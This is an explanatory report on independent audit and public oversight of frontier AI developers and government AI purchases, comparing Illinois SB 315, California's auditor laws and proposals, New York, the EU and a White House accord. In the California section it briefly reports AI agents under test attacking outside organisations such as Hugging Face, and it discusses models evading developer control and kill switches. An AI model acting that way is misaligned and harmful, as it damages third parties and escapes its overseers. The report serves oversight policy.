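# Independent audit and public oversight of AI developers and of governments that buy AI

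## What is an independent audit, and which failures should it catch?

In an independent audit, an outside party checks an organisation's claims or conduct against set criteria and reports a conclusion. Accountants audit company accounts this way, and outside bodies do something similar for aircraft, food and consumer products. Policymakers, advocates and some industry leaders now want the same for artificial intelligence (AI). The idea applies both to the companies that build AI systems and to the public bodies that buy them.

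Among AI developers, frontier developers get the most attention. These are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They test their own models and publish accounts of the results, which outsiders can seldom check. Public buyers, such as benefits offices and police forces, spend public money on AI systems and may know little about how they work. They use these systems to make decisions about people who had no say in which system was chosen.

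Outsiders can audit an AI developer or a government that buys AI, inquire into its conflicts of interest (private stakes that could sway someone's official or professional judgement), and review the computing power, energy and money it uses. For safety, much depends on whether these checks can detect governance failures, which are breakdowns in how an organisation decides, checks or discloses. A model that explains how to make a poison has a fault. If the company's testers found the fault but nobody told the executives who approved the release, the company also has a governance failure.

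People use the word "audit" loosely in this field. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), an explainer from the US advocacy group Center for Democracy and Technology, uses "third-party assessment" as a general term for outsiders assessing, evaluating, auditing or verifying AI systems. These practices differ in what they can find.

### The parts of an audit

*ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), a standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), sets out what accountants require of an audit of anything other than past financial accounts. The subject can be an IT system, or conduct such as corporate governance and compliance with regulation, so the standard does not rule out an audit of how an AI company makes safety decisions. The audit needs an auditor, an audited party and at least one user who will rely on the result. The audited party can be a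 user, but not the only one. The audit also needs criteria to judge against, enough evidence of good enough quality, and a written report with a conclusion.

Suppose a developer has promised to test every new model for its ability to help with cyberattacks, and to release none until a named safety officer has signed the results. A government department that wants to use the models is the user of the audit report. The auditor takes the promise as the criterion and picks a sample of releases. For each one, the auditor compares the signature date with the release date and reads the test results. The auditor also interviews the officer, then reports whether the developer kept its promise.

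Much of the difficulty of an audit lies in its criteria. The IAASB requires them to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and does not accept vague expectations, so an auditor cannot measure a company against a pledge to take safety seriously. The choice of criteria also affects the result. In the board's example, one company might measure customer satisfaction by the complaints it resolved and another by repeat purchases. AI has few settled benchmarks. According to the Center for Democracy and Technology, there is little agreement on the key risks, and it remains very hard to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. An auditor can still check whether a company kept its own promises, but a company that promised little will pass easily.

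The auditor also needs control over the work. Under the IAASB's standard, the auditor decides which procedures to carry out, when, and how far to take them. If the client's restrictions would prevent the auditor from reaching a conclusion, the auditor must not accept the job as an assurance engagement (the standard's term for this kind of check) unless the law requires it. By contrast, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for audits of frontier developers, that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use non-public information.

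The roles can also be combined or divided. BABL AI's *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, a commentary from an AI audit firm, describes a case in which the developer is audited, a specialist technical firm takes the measurements, and a regulator both commissions the audit and relies on the report. A law that requires "an audit" without specifying who fills each role leaves room for the company to decide.

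### Checks that resemble an audit

A model evaluation measures what a model can do or tends to do, for instance by setting it hacking tasks. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" more broadly for any measurement of AI systems or of the organisations that run them, "verification" for confirming one specific claim, and "audit" for a systematic examination of evidence that gives assurance about claims or standards. An evaluation can supply evidence for an audit, but on its own it does not show what the company did about the results. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) similarly argues that an assessment has to cover process as well as outcomes. Some outside testing does not check a claim. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, notes that developers also bring in outsiders for specialist expertise or for extra capacity during intensive testing. Any outside group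 that tests a company's models or safeguards is an assessor, whether or not its work amounts to an audit.

In an inspection, an official normally visits a place under legal authority to check whether conditions there meet the rules. The inspector does not need the owner's agreement and may have the power to order changes. An auditor usually works under a contract, examines a longer period, and can report findings but not order changes.

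Internal audit evaluates an organisation's governance, risk management and internal controls from within. Internal controls are the rules, checks and systems an organisation uses to make sure that people follow its policies. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes internal audit as standard in listed companies, financial firms and public institutions. Internal auditors report directly to the board and are supposed to have unrestricted access to information, which would let them see more, and more often, than most outsiders. A company may hire an outside firm as its internal auditor, but the work still primarily serves the company's board, and the public may never read the findings.

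Public auditors carry out performance audits, which examine whether a programme is well run and worth its cost, as well as whether its accounts are correct. The Air Force Audit Agency's *Performance/Operational Audits* lists effectiveness, economy, efficiency, internal control and compliance among the possible objectives. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal spending for Congress. Its *Performance Audit Discussion* (2021) adds ethics, meaning that auditors may examine whether officials ran a programme for the public or for private gain. A performance audit of an AI purchase could examine whether the agency needed the system, whether it paid a fair price, and whether the system does the work it was bought to do.

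A legal investigation starts from a suspicion that someone broke the law. Under the IAASB's *ISA 240 (Revised)* (2025), the standard on fraud in audits of company accounts, an auditor may identify or suspect fraud but does not legally determine whether it occurred. Accountants also run forensic investigations, which fall between an audit and a legal investigation. Crowe, an accounting firm, explains in *Fraud Risk in the Financial Statement Audit* that forensic investigations differ from audits in purpose, scope, approach to evidence and form of report, and that they become appropriate when there are specific allegations or signs of a scheme to follow up.

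The work falls to different bodies, and their reach differs.

| Who checks | Whom they check | What they usually ask |
|---|---|---|
| Private auditors and assessors | AI developers | Do the company's claims hold, and does its practice meet the criteria? |
| National audit offices and inspectors general | Public bodies that buy AI | Is the programme lawful, well run and worth its cost? |
| Prosecutors, regulators and parliaments | Both | Did anyone break the law, and what do lawmakers and the public need to know? |

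A national audit office is the state body that audits government spending and performance; the GAO is the American one. An inspector general is a watchdog inside a US government agency but independent of its management. The categories in the table overlap somewhat. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are government bodies, but they act as assessors when they test developers' models before release. Private firms also sometimes work to public rules. GAO's *Updating Government Auditing Standards* (2024) explains that federal, state and local auditors and inspectors general use the US government's auditing standards, known as the Yellow Book, as do the auditors of organisations that receive government awards. The latest edition, GAO's *Government Auditing Standards 2024 Revision* (2024), applies to performance audits that begin on or after December 15,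 2025.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

How much an auditor's conclusion can be trusted depends partly on how much work the auditor did. Accountants use "assurance" to mean the degree of confidence an auditor claims for a conclusion, and the IAASB recognises two levels. For reasonable assurance, the auditor reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and then gives an opinion, for example that the company kept its testing promise. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk, and reports only whether anything came to their attention that suggests the claim is materially wrong, meaning wrong enough to matter to a user.

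In the testing example, an auditor who aims at reasonable assurance has to understand the controls around the release decision, judge whether their design makes sense, and confirm that they exist by doing more than asking the staff in charge. If the conclusion relies on those controls, the auditor must also gather evidence that they operated effectively. An auditor who aims at limited assurance concentrates on the places where the claim is most likely to be false and investigates further only if something there looks wrong.

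Under the IAASB's rules, criteria too vague for reasonable assurance are also too vague for limited assurance. An auditor who cannot get enough evidence for reasonable assurance may not switch to limited assurance for that reason. The second rule matters for AI because a company might prefer to withhold its logs and accept a limited-assurance report. Brundage and colleagues propose a finer scale for AI, with four levels of assurance.

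### Error and concealment

Even reasonable assurance is "a high, but not absolute, level of assurance", according to the IAASB standard on fraud. It is weakest against deliberate deception. Fraud is intentional and error is not, though both can produce the same false figure. Someone who lies will often hide the evidence that a mistake would leave, so a procedure that works well for finding errors may fail to find fraud. The IAASB considers fraud by management harder to detect than fraud by other employees, because managers can often manipulate records or override the controls that would stop anyone else.

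Ordinary audit practice does not assume deceit. The IAASB lets an auditor accept documents as genuine unless there is reason to doubt them or the job is to authenticate them. Under its fraud standard, the auditor must investigate when managers and staff give inconsistent answers or when a record looks inauthentic. The board revised that standard amid what IAASB (2025) called global scrutiny of the auditor's role in detecting fraud. The new version applies to accounting periods beginning on or after December 15, 2026.

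The rule on accepting documents is part of the IAASB's 2013 rules for checks on matters other than past accounts, so it would apply directly to an audit of an AI company under those rules. The fraud standard covers only audits of financial statements, so its warnings apply to AI only by analogy. The analogy seems fair on the most important point, which is that the people who could hide a bad safety result, or describe a test more favourably than it deserves, are often the people who would give the auditor the file. Brundage and colleagues expect lighter audits to catch some honest mistakes but to be less likely to catch deliberate deception, and in January 2026 they judged that the audits designed to catch deception were not yet feasible.

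### Five kinds of governance failure

Safety-relevant governance failures, whether at a developer or at a public buyer, fall into five kinds. The examples are invented.

1. An organisation does not follow its stated policy. A developer promises to complete its safety tests before every release and ships a model while the tests are still running.
2. A control is missing or does not work. A company restricts an unreleased model to twenty researchers, but a faulty permission setting lets every employee use it.
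3. Someone keeps information from those who decide or regulate. Testers find that a model gives useful help with weapons design, and their manager leaves the result out of the board's briefing.
4. A private interest distorts a decision. A health official who owns shares in an AI supplier steers a hospital contract to it, although a rival's system made fewer errors.
5. An organisation hides an activity altogether. A developer trains a powerful model, puts it to work inside the company and tells no outsider that it exists.

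One event can involve several of these failures, and the list does not separate honest failures from dishonest ones. A broken permission setting is probably an accident, but a missing briefing paper might be a mistake or a cover-up, and the auditor may not be able to tell which.

Different kinds of failure need different evidence. An auditor can find a broken promise by comparing the policy with dated records. A faulty control may look perfect on paper, so the auditor has to test it or watch it in use. To find withheld information, someone needs access to both what the testers knew and what the board or the regulator received, and has to compare them. A private interest may leave no trace in safety documents, since the evidence is in shareholdings, contracts and job offers. Commercial pressure is a related but broader problem. Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on safety teams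 to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early so that a product ships on time.

An auditor who samples from a company's own list of models will never find one that the company left off the list, however carefully the auditor reads. To detect hidden activity, the auditor needs a record that such activity always produces. Records of computing use are the obvious candidate, because training a large model takes so much computing power. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see how a company allocates its computing hardware. They note that a gap in that account could mean that the company is misleading the auditor, or merely that it has lost track of its own work.

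### What published safety documents leave open

Frontier developers already publish safety policies and "system cards" that describe a model's tests and risks. An auditor can use the promises in these documents as criteria for an audit. The documents are much weaker evidence that the company kept those promises, because the company wrote them and chose what to include. Brundage and colleagues found that public information rarely gives the exact conditions of a test, shows whether the result holds more widely, or reveals whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. Their survey of practice up to December 2025 also found system cards that mention outside evaluators without naming them, which makes it hard to follow up.

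Publishing more would help only up to a point. Some details should stay secret, such as how a model might assist with biological weapons or how to get around its safeguards, and others take an expert to interpret. Even an accurate document can mislead, because developers run many versions of their models at once and a description of the flagship product may leave out a riskier internal version. Developers also change the filters, instructions and tools around a model after release, so a description may be out of date within months.

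Several of the people who make this case have a stake in it, since the paper's co-writers include staff of METR and Apollo Research, two organisations that assess AI models. Gomez and colleagues, writing about internal audit in December 2025, found a similar gap. Assurance at frontier developers was largely confined to narrow technical matters, and they found little evidence that anyone was checking company-wide governance or compliance with the companies' own safety frameworks. Aidan Homewood co-wrote the audit proposal and advised on the internal audit paper, so the two groups are not wholly separate. Still, a developer with an outside report on whether it follows its safety framework could disprove the claim in its own case by publishing the conclusion.

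## Which laws and pledges call for audits of AI developers?

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require AI developers to undergo regular independent audits. California has passed rules for AI auditors but does not require developers to hire one, although its government now recommends such a requirement. New York's law requires disclosure but not audits. The European Union (EU) expects developers of the riskiest models to let outsiders test them, and six US companies have signed a voluntary White House pledge that calls for an outside auditor.

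### Illinois: a yearly audit from 2028

Illinois Senate Bill (SB) 315 passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Earlier rules in California, New York and the EU generally have developers assess their own risks and disclose how they manage them. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Cooley, describes independent verification as the bill's significant addition.

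The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers anyone who trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Only a "large frontier developer" must be audited, meaning one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up with less revenue could train a very capable model without an audit, but it would still have to publish a short transparency report and tell the state about serious incidents.

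The act concerns catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The audit therefore does not cover discrimination, privacy or most everyday harms.

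From January 1, 2028, a large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework that addresses ten subjects. They include the capability thresholds at which a model could become catastrophically dangerous, the security of unreleased model weights (a trained model's numerical parameters), and the risks of models the developer uses internally. The framework must also describe the governance practices that put the rest into effect. The developer sets the thresholds itself. If it materially changes the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

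The audit duty begins on the same date, or 90 days after a company first counts as large if that is later. Each year the developer must hire a third party to audit its compliance with Section 10 of the act. That section contains the framework duty, the transparency reports, a duty to send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use, and a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Because Section 10 also obliges the company to comply with its own framework, an auditor can check its conduct as well as its paperwork. But the company writes most of the criteria, and although it must cover all ten subjects, it can promise very little on each.

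Some duties fall outside the required audit. Section 15 requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours, and Section 20 protects employees who raise concerns. An auditor has to examine how well the company follows its framework when responding to incidents, but need not check whether it met the 72-hour deadline.

The auditor must report whether the developer "has substantially complied" with Section 10, describe and explain any material deviation, and recommend improvements where applicable. The report must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether it has designated senior people with real authority to run them. It must describe the audit's method, the kind of information reviewed, and the participants and their conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. The act also bars financial ties between the auditor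 and the developer and any fee that depends on the audit's result.

The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents that the company published with redactions. The company may restrict note-taking and copying or require the auditor to read files on its premises. These limits may be sensible for files that describe how to misuse a model, but they make it harder to compare documents or have a colleague check the work.

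The act requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" but specifies neither a standard nor a level of assurance. The required statement on substantial compliance reads more like a reasonable-assurance opinion than a limited-assurance one, but an auditor and a client could still disagree about how much evidence the statement requires.

Of the five kinds of failure set out earlier, this audit is best suited to broken policies and faulty controls. It could also expose information that staff kept from executives, if the auditor asks for both sides' files. No clause requires the auditor to look into decision-makers' private interests or to compare the company's computing use with its list of models. Without that comparison, the audit would probably miss a model that the company hid.

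### Who reads the Illinois report

If an auditor finds in 2028 that a developer released a model before finishing a risk assessment that its framework required, the auditor describes the deviation in its report and delivers the report to the developer. Within 30 days the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy of the report on its website. It must also send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and to the state's emergency management agency, which administers the act. The Attorney General can then sue, because a large developer that fails to follow its own framework breaks the law.

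The developer redacts the report itself and may remove what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. The act gives state officials access to the report "with redactions" on request, but no clause expressly gives them a right to the full version.

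The Illinois General Assembly must have foreseen that officials might obtain unredacted audit reports, because it exempted any in the state's possession from freedom-of-information requests. A company might hand over its copy voluntarily, or the Attorney General might obtain it in a lawsuit. The copy should still exist by then, since the developer must keep it for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards. But officials would first need a reason to seek it, and they would be starting from a version the company had redacted. If the company removed too much, the Attorney General could argue that it had failed to publish a compliant report, which is also a violation, but proving that would require seeing the missing text.

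A stronger California bill, SB 1047, would have let the Attorney General see the unredacted audit report on request, according to the bill record at Legiplex, a legislative database. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024.

Penalties in Illinois run up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the Attorney General can bring a case. A company violates the act if it skips the audit, misleads the public about catastrophic risk, fails to report an incident or departs from its framework. For a developer just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, and for the largest companies it is far less. Publicity may worry them more than the fine. The penalty section does not mention auditors, so a careless auditor faces no penalty under the act, though it risks its reputation and perhaps a claim by its client.

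### California: rules for auditors, and no duty to hire one

SB 53, California's main law on frontier developers, dates from September 2025 and requires them to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The Governor of California (2025) also noted that it protects whistleblowers and sets a civil penalty that the Attorney General can enforce. In the bill's findings, reproduced in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), lawmakers called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting by frontier developers". The law has developers do this reporting themselves and provides no outside check on it.

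An earlier draft would have required independent audits starting in 2030, but lawmakers dropped the requirement as one of several changes to meet opponents' concerns, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

A year later, California passed two laws on AI auditors. On September 9, 2026, Newsom signed SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, and Assembly Bill (AB) 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* quotes Bauer-Kahan as saying, "We cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework." Neither law requires developers to commission an audit, despite the article's headline. Mondaq's legal briefing *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes a framework with two tiers.

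The first tier, under AB 1405, is compulsory for auditors. From January 1, 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. Applicants must list their certifications and the California laws under which they audit, and submit a standard operating procedure that refers to applicable standards. Registered auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. AB 1405 also sets rules on independence and requires reports to include the audit's scope, results and remediation measures.

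The second tier, under SB 813, is optional. The state can designate an auditor with demonstrated expertise as an "independent verification organisation", which should help customers tell capable auditors from those that have only registered.

A covered audit is one that assesses the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor in San Francisco who checked a developer only against the Illinois act would seem to fall outside that definition. California developers still have one reason to buy an audit, because one of the new laws allows an audit to help reduce a company's liability for harm that its AI causes, according to Mondaq. The state therefore regulates auditors but leaves developers to decide whether to hire one, based on their lawyers' advice about risk.

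Newsom moved to change this within days, signing Executive Order N-9-26 on September 18 after AI agents being tested had attacked outside organisations, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The order requires the state to publish application criteria for verification organisations by May 1, 2027, and to complete key work on the auditor registry by December 1, 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. It also convened experts to consider stronger laws.

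TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* lists four proposals that the order put forward for consideration. Frontier developers might have to host a verification organisation on site for regular audits. Companies might have to get an outside check of the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments they already file. Developers might need a "kill switch" and an outsider to verify that it works. The state might also widen its definition of a critical safety incident to include losses of control such as the Hugging Face attack.

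### What California's advisers recommended

California's Government Operations Agency delivered its report in November 2026, after consulting the state's Office of Emergency Services and four experts. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) identifies the experts as Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer; the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield; Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office; and the political theorist Rob Reich. The report's main recommendation is that the state, rather than the companies, set baseline safety standards. Companies would then undergo independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment.

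Under California's proposal, a verifier would judge a company against public criteria, whereas an Illinois auditor mainly checks whether the company met the Section 10 rules and its own promises. Licensed verification organisations would turn the state's standards into test procedures, assess models continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by the Turkish news agency Anadolu. The regulator would therefore see material that the Illinois act lets companies redact.

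CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state could revoke the licence of an auditor that lacked independence or technical skill, and might assign auditors to companies instead of letting companies choose their own. Developers would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours, instead of 15 days, and disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. Whistleblower protections would extend to contractors and former employees, who are often freer to talk to an auditor than current staff. A surcharge on the fees that companies pay auditors would help fund CalCompute, a planned public computing service.

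The report also recommends emergency powers beyond audits. Officials could order a developer to halt a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of the model. The order would take effect immediately, and the developer could challenge it in court. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the danger and lift the order once the danger had passed.

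None of this is law yet, and the accounts differ on who would be covered. The governor's office promises baseline standards for all AI developers, while the Anadolu account refers to major developers of advanced models. Legislators could introduce bills from December 7, 2026. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reported that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after he takes office in January.

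### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), a legal summary. Under the amended act, as under SB 53, developers assess their own risks and publish what they do about them. Illinois lawmakers drew on both acts when they wrote SB 315, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither act contains the Illinois audit requirement. A New York regulator who doubted a developer's account therefore could not check it against a yearly outside report.

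The EU's AI Act places binding duties on developers of general-purpose models that may pose "systemic risk". The act presumes such risk when training uses more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois figure. Developers can show that they comply in several ways, including by signing a voluntary code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. Those that sign the code's safety chapter agree to have qualified independent outsiders evaluate their models for systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests. They also agree to include available outside reports in what they send to the Commission's AI Office.

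Signatories may skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as a comparable model that has already passed assessment. They may also skip it if they searched early for qualified evaluators and could not find any, but they must then allow for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The AI Act lets the Commission investigate and fine developers.

The EU and Illinois duties could complement each other, since an EU evaluator tests the model and an Illinois auditor checks how the company behaves.

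### Washington: early access and a voluntary accord

No federal statute requires frontier developers to undergo audits. An executive order that President Donald Trump signed in June 2026 asks developers to give the government access to advanced models for a month before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). This access lets officials test a model but not audit the company.

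The proposed Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would have the Department of Energy itself test advanced systems before release. The VET AI Act, which Senators John Hickenlooper and Shelley Moore Capito introduced in 2024, would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write voluntary guidelines for outside assurance of AI, giving private auditors criteria to use.

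On September 29, 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that sets out four layers of control. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces its clauses:

1. Each company puts internal controls in place to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment. The controls cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not hack into systems.
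2. An internal team makes sure that the controls, monitoring and detection work, and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external "auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the control teams and from the internal and external auditors, and sees that the company fixes what they find.

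The arrangement resembles the one in large listed companies, where an audit committee of the board hears from internal and external auditors. It addresses one weakness in AI governance, because an outsider who reports to independent directors can bypass a manager who would rather hide a bad result. Much depends on how a company reads the third clause, which seems to let it choose an evaluator who runs a few tests on one model rather than choose an auditor.

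The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", but National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that it provides for no penalties, supervising agency or certification process. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, adds that it sets no common auditor or testing method and leaves the companies to meet and develop standards. The four clauses do not require anyone to publish an auditor's report or show it to the government, so an outsider may be unable to tell whether a signatory has kept its commitments. The signatories did accept that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

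Federal action could also replace the Illinois audit. If the state agency designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document with equivalent rules on incident reporting and independent audits, a developer may choose to follow that instead and count as compliant in Illinois. A developer that then breached the federal standard would also violate the Illinois act. The accord does not seem to qualify, because its four clauses set no standard for reporting incidents.

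| Measure | Who it covers | Mandatory outside check? | What the outsider examines | Who sees the report | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Yes, yearly from 2028 | Compliance with Section 10 and the company's own framework; internal controls | The public and state officials, with redactions | Up to $1 million for a first violation, then up to $3 million each |
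| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | No | Nothing | No audit report | Civil penalty for breaking the law's other duties |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | AI auditors | No | Controls that a company needs to comply with state law | The client; the auditor keeps it for ten years | Unregistered auditors may not sell covered audits from 2029 |
| California's November 2026 recommendations | AI developers; legislation would fix the scope | Yes, if lawmakers agree | Safety during training, development and deployment | State regulators, unredacted | Weak auditors lose their licence; the state can halt a model in an emergency |
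| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers | No | Nothing | No audit report | No audit duty to breach |
| EU code of practice | Signatories whose models may pose systemic risk | Yes for signatories, with two exceptions | The model | The Commission's AI Office | The Commission can investigate and fine under the AI Act |
| White House Accord | Six signatory companies | No, a pledge | Whether controls, monitoring and detection work | A committee of the company's board | No legal penalty |

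### Are audit mandates premature?

Independent evaluation has wide support in principle. Nearly 30 countries back a joint statement that calls for it, and more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September 2026 supporting standards for evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Industry groups have been warier of legal mandates. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed SB 53 while it still required audits, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). The California Chamber of Commerce and a coalition of technology trade groups wanted amendments. In Illinois, the yearly audit remained "contentious among some industry groups", according to the law firm Freeman Mathis & Gary's summary, *Illinois Legislature Passes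 Landmark AI Safety Bill*.

The objection to mandating audits now is that nobody yet certifies auditors of frontier AI, and there is no agreed standard for their work. A company would have to buy a service whose quality it could not judge, and the public might mistake a signed report for proof of safety. Much of this is true. The researchers' letter would have little purpose if satisfactory standards already existed, and California does not expect to publish criteria for its verification organisations until May 2027. If a law refers to "generally accepted auditing standards" in a field that has none of its own, each auditor has to decide what the phrase means.

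Supporters of the Illinois act can reply that its audits start only in 2028, almost 18 months after the governor signed it, which leaves time to write standards and train auditors. A fixed date also gives audit firms a reason to invest in the skills, which they might not do if demand were uncertain. Few companies have both the revenue and the computing power to fall under the act, so the first year would not need many auditors.

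The timetable is still tight. California's criteria should appear eight months before the Illinois duty begins, and its registry work should finish one month before. Neither would bind an Illinois auditor. The Illinois act puts no one in charge of writing standards or licensing auditors, so the extra time helps only if someone else uses it to do that work. The six companies in the White House Accord have promised to develop standards together, but then the companies facing audits would be writing the criteria.

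How much the lack of standards matters depends on what the auditor has to decide. The IAASB's general standard already covers checking whether a company finished a risk assessment before it released a model. But an auditor judging whether a company set its threshold for biological risk in the right place needs scientific methods that experts still dispute. The Illinois audit mostly checks procedure, so it could begin before the science is settled. The lack of standards is a bigger problem for California's plan, because verifiers there would have to turn safety standards into tests of the models themselves.

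The Illinois act makes no exception for a shortage of auditors. An EU signatory that cannot find a qualified evaluator may go ahead without one, but a large developer in Illinois that cannot find a competent auditor breaks the law. Lawmakers could copy the EU exception, though this would reward companies that search half-heartedly. The state agency must recommend updates to the act in an annual report, the first of which is due on January 1, 2029, a year after the audit duty begins.

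## Have earlier audit mandates for algorithms worked?

Like Illinois, New York City and the EU ordered audits of algorithms before anyone had agreed how to do them. New York City has required yearly bias audits of hiring software since July 2023. The EU requires the largest online platforms and search engines to hire an auditor every year, and these companies published their first reports in late 2024. The New York audits have revealed little about discrimination, partly because few employers have published one. The European auditors have reported many failures, but it is harder to tell whether the platforms changed much as a result.

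### New York's impact ratio

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to "automated employment decision tools", which score, rank or classify candidates for a job or promotion. An employer that uses one must hire an independent auditor to examine it each year. The employer must also post a summary of the results online and tell candidates about the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. It published two drafts of the detailed rules and held a public hearing on each before adopting the final version, according to its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023).

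The auditor's main task is to calculate an impact ratio for each group, which is the group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If the software advances 50 of 100 male applicants and 42 of 100 female applicants, the men's impact ratio is 1 and the women's is 0.42 ÷ 0.50, or 0.84. If the software scores candidates instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median. The auditor repeats the calculation for race and ethnicity and for combinations such as Hispanic women.

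US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, though this "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb and not a legal definition of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, and under the department's guidance employers need not act on the results, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the software without breaking this law, although it might well lose a discrimination case under another law.

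The measure also leaves out age and disability, and a score above the median may have little to do with who gets an interview. If an employer interviews only the top tenth of candidates, two groups could score above the median equally often, and the audit would report a perfect ratio even if one group got nearly all the interviews.

Missing data can matter even more. Suppose another 20 people applied in the example above without giving their sex. The auditor must report how many there were but leaves them out of the calculation. If all 20 were women whom the software rejected, the women's selection rate would be 42 out of 120, or 35%, and their impact ratio would fall from 0.84 to 0.70. If they were all women whom it advanced, the ratio would be about 1.03.

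Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, calculated this kind of range for the audits that employers and software vendors had published. In 83% of the audits, race or sex data was missing for some applicants. In the worst case, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. The researchers, some of whom work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), accept that the worst case is unlikely. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants resembled the others, the figure was still 28%.

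### Employers decide whether the law applies

Under the department's rules, software counts as a decision tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other considerations, including human judgement. Two employers could therefore use the same product and have different duties, depending on how each describes its hiring process. Each employer decides for itself whether its software meets the definition, and the law provides no formal way to challenge that decision.

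In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues tested what a job seeker could find. They recruited 155 students at Cornell University and gave them a list of 391 employers, most of which had hired recent Cornell graduates. In October and November 2023, the students spent up to 30 minutes searching each employer's website and its profiles on two job sites. The researchers checked everything the students found and then emailed the employers in case they had missed something. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, they found 14 reports and 12 notices.

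The other employers did not necessarily break the law. They might not use such software, might have decided that their software falls outside the definition, or might have commissioned an audit and kept it private. The researchers call this "null compliance" because an outsider who finds no report cannot tell which explanation is true. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The sample also leans towards professional jobs, and the results may differ for warehouse or restaurant hiring.

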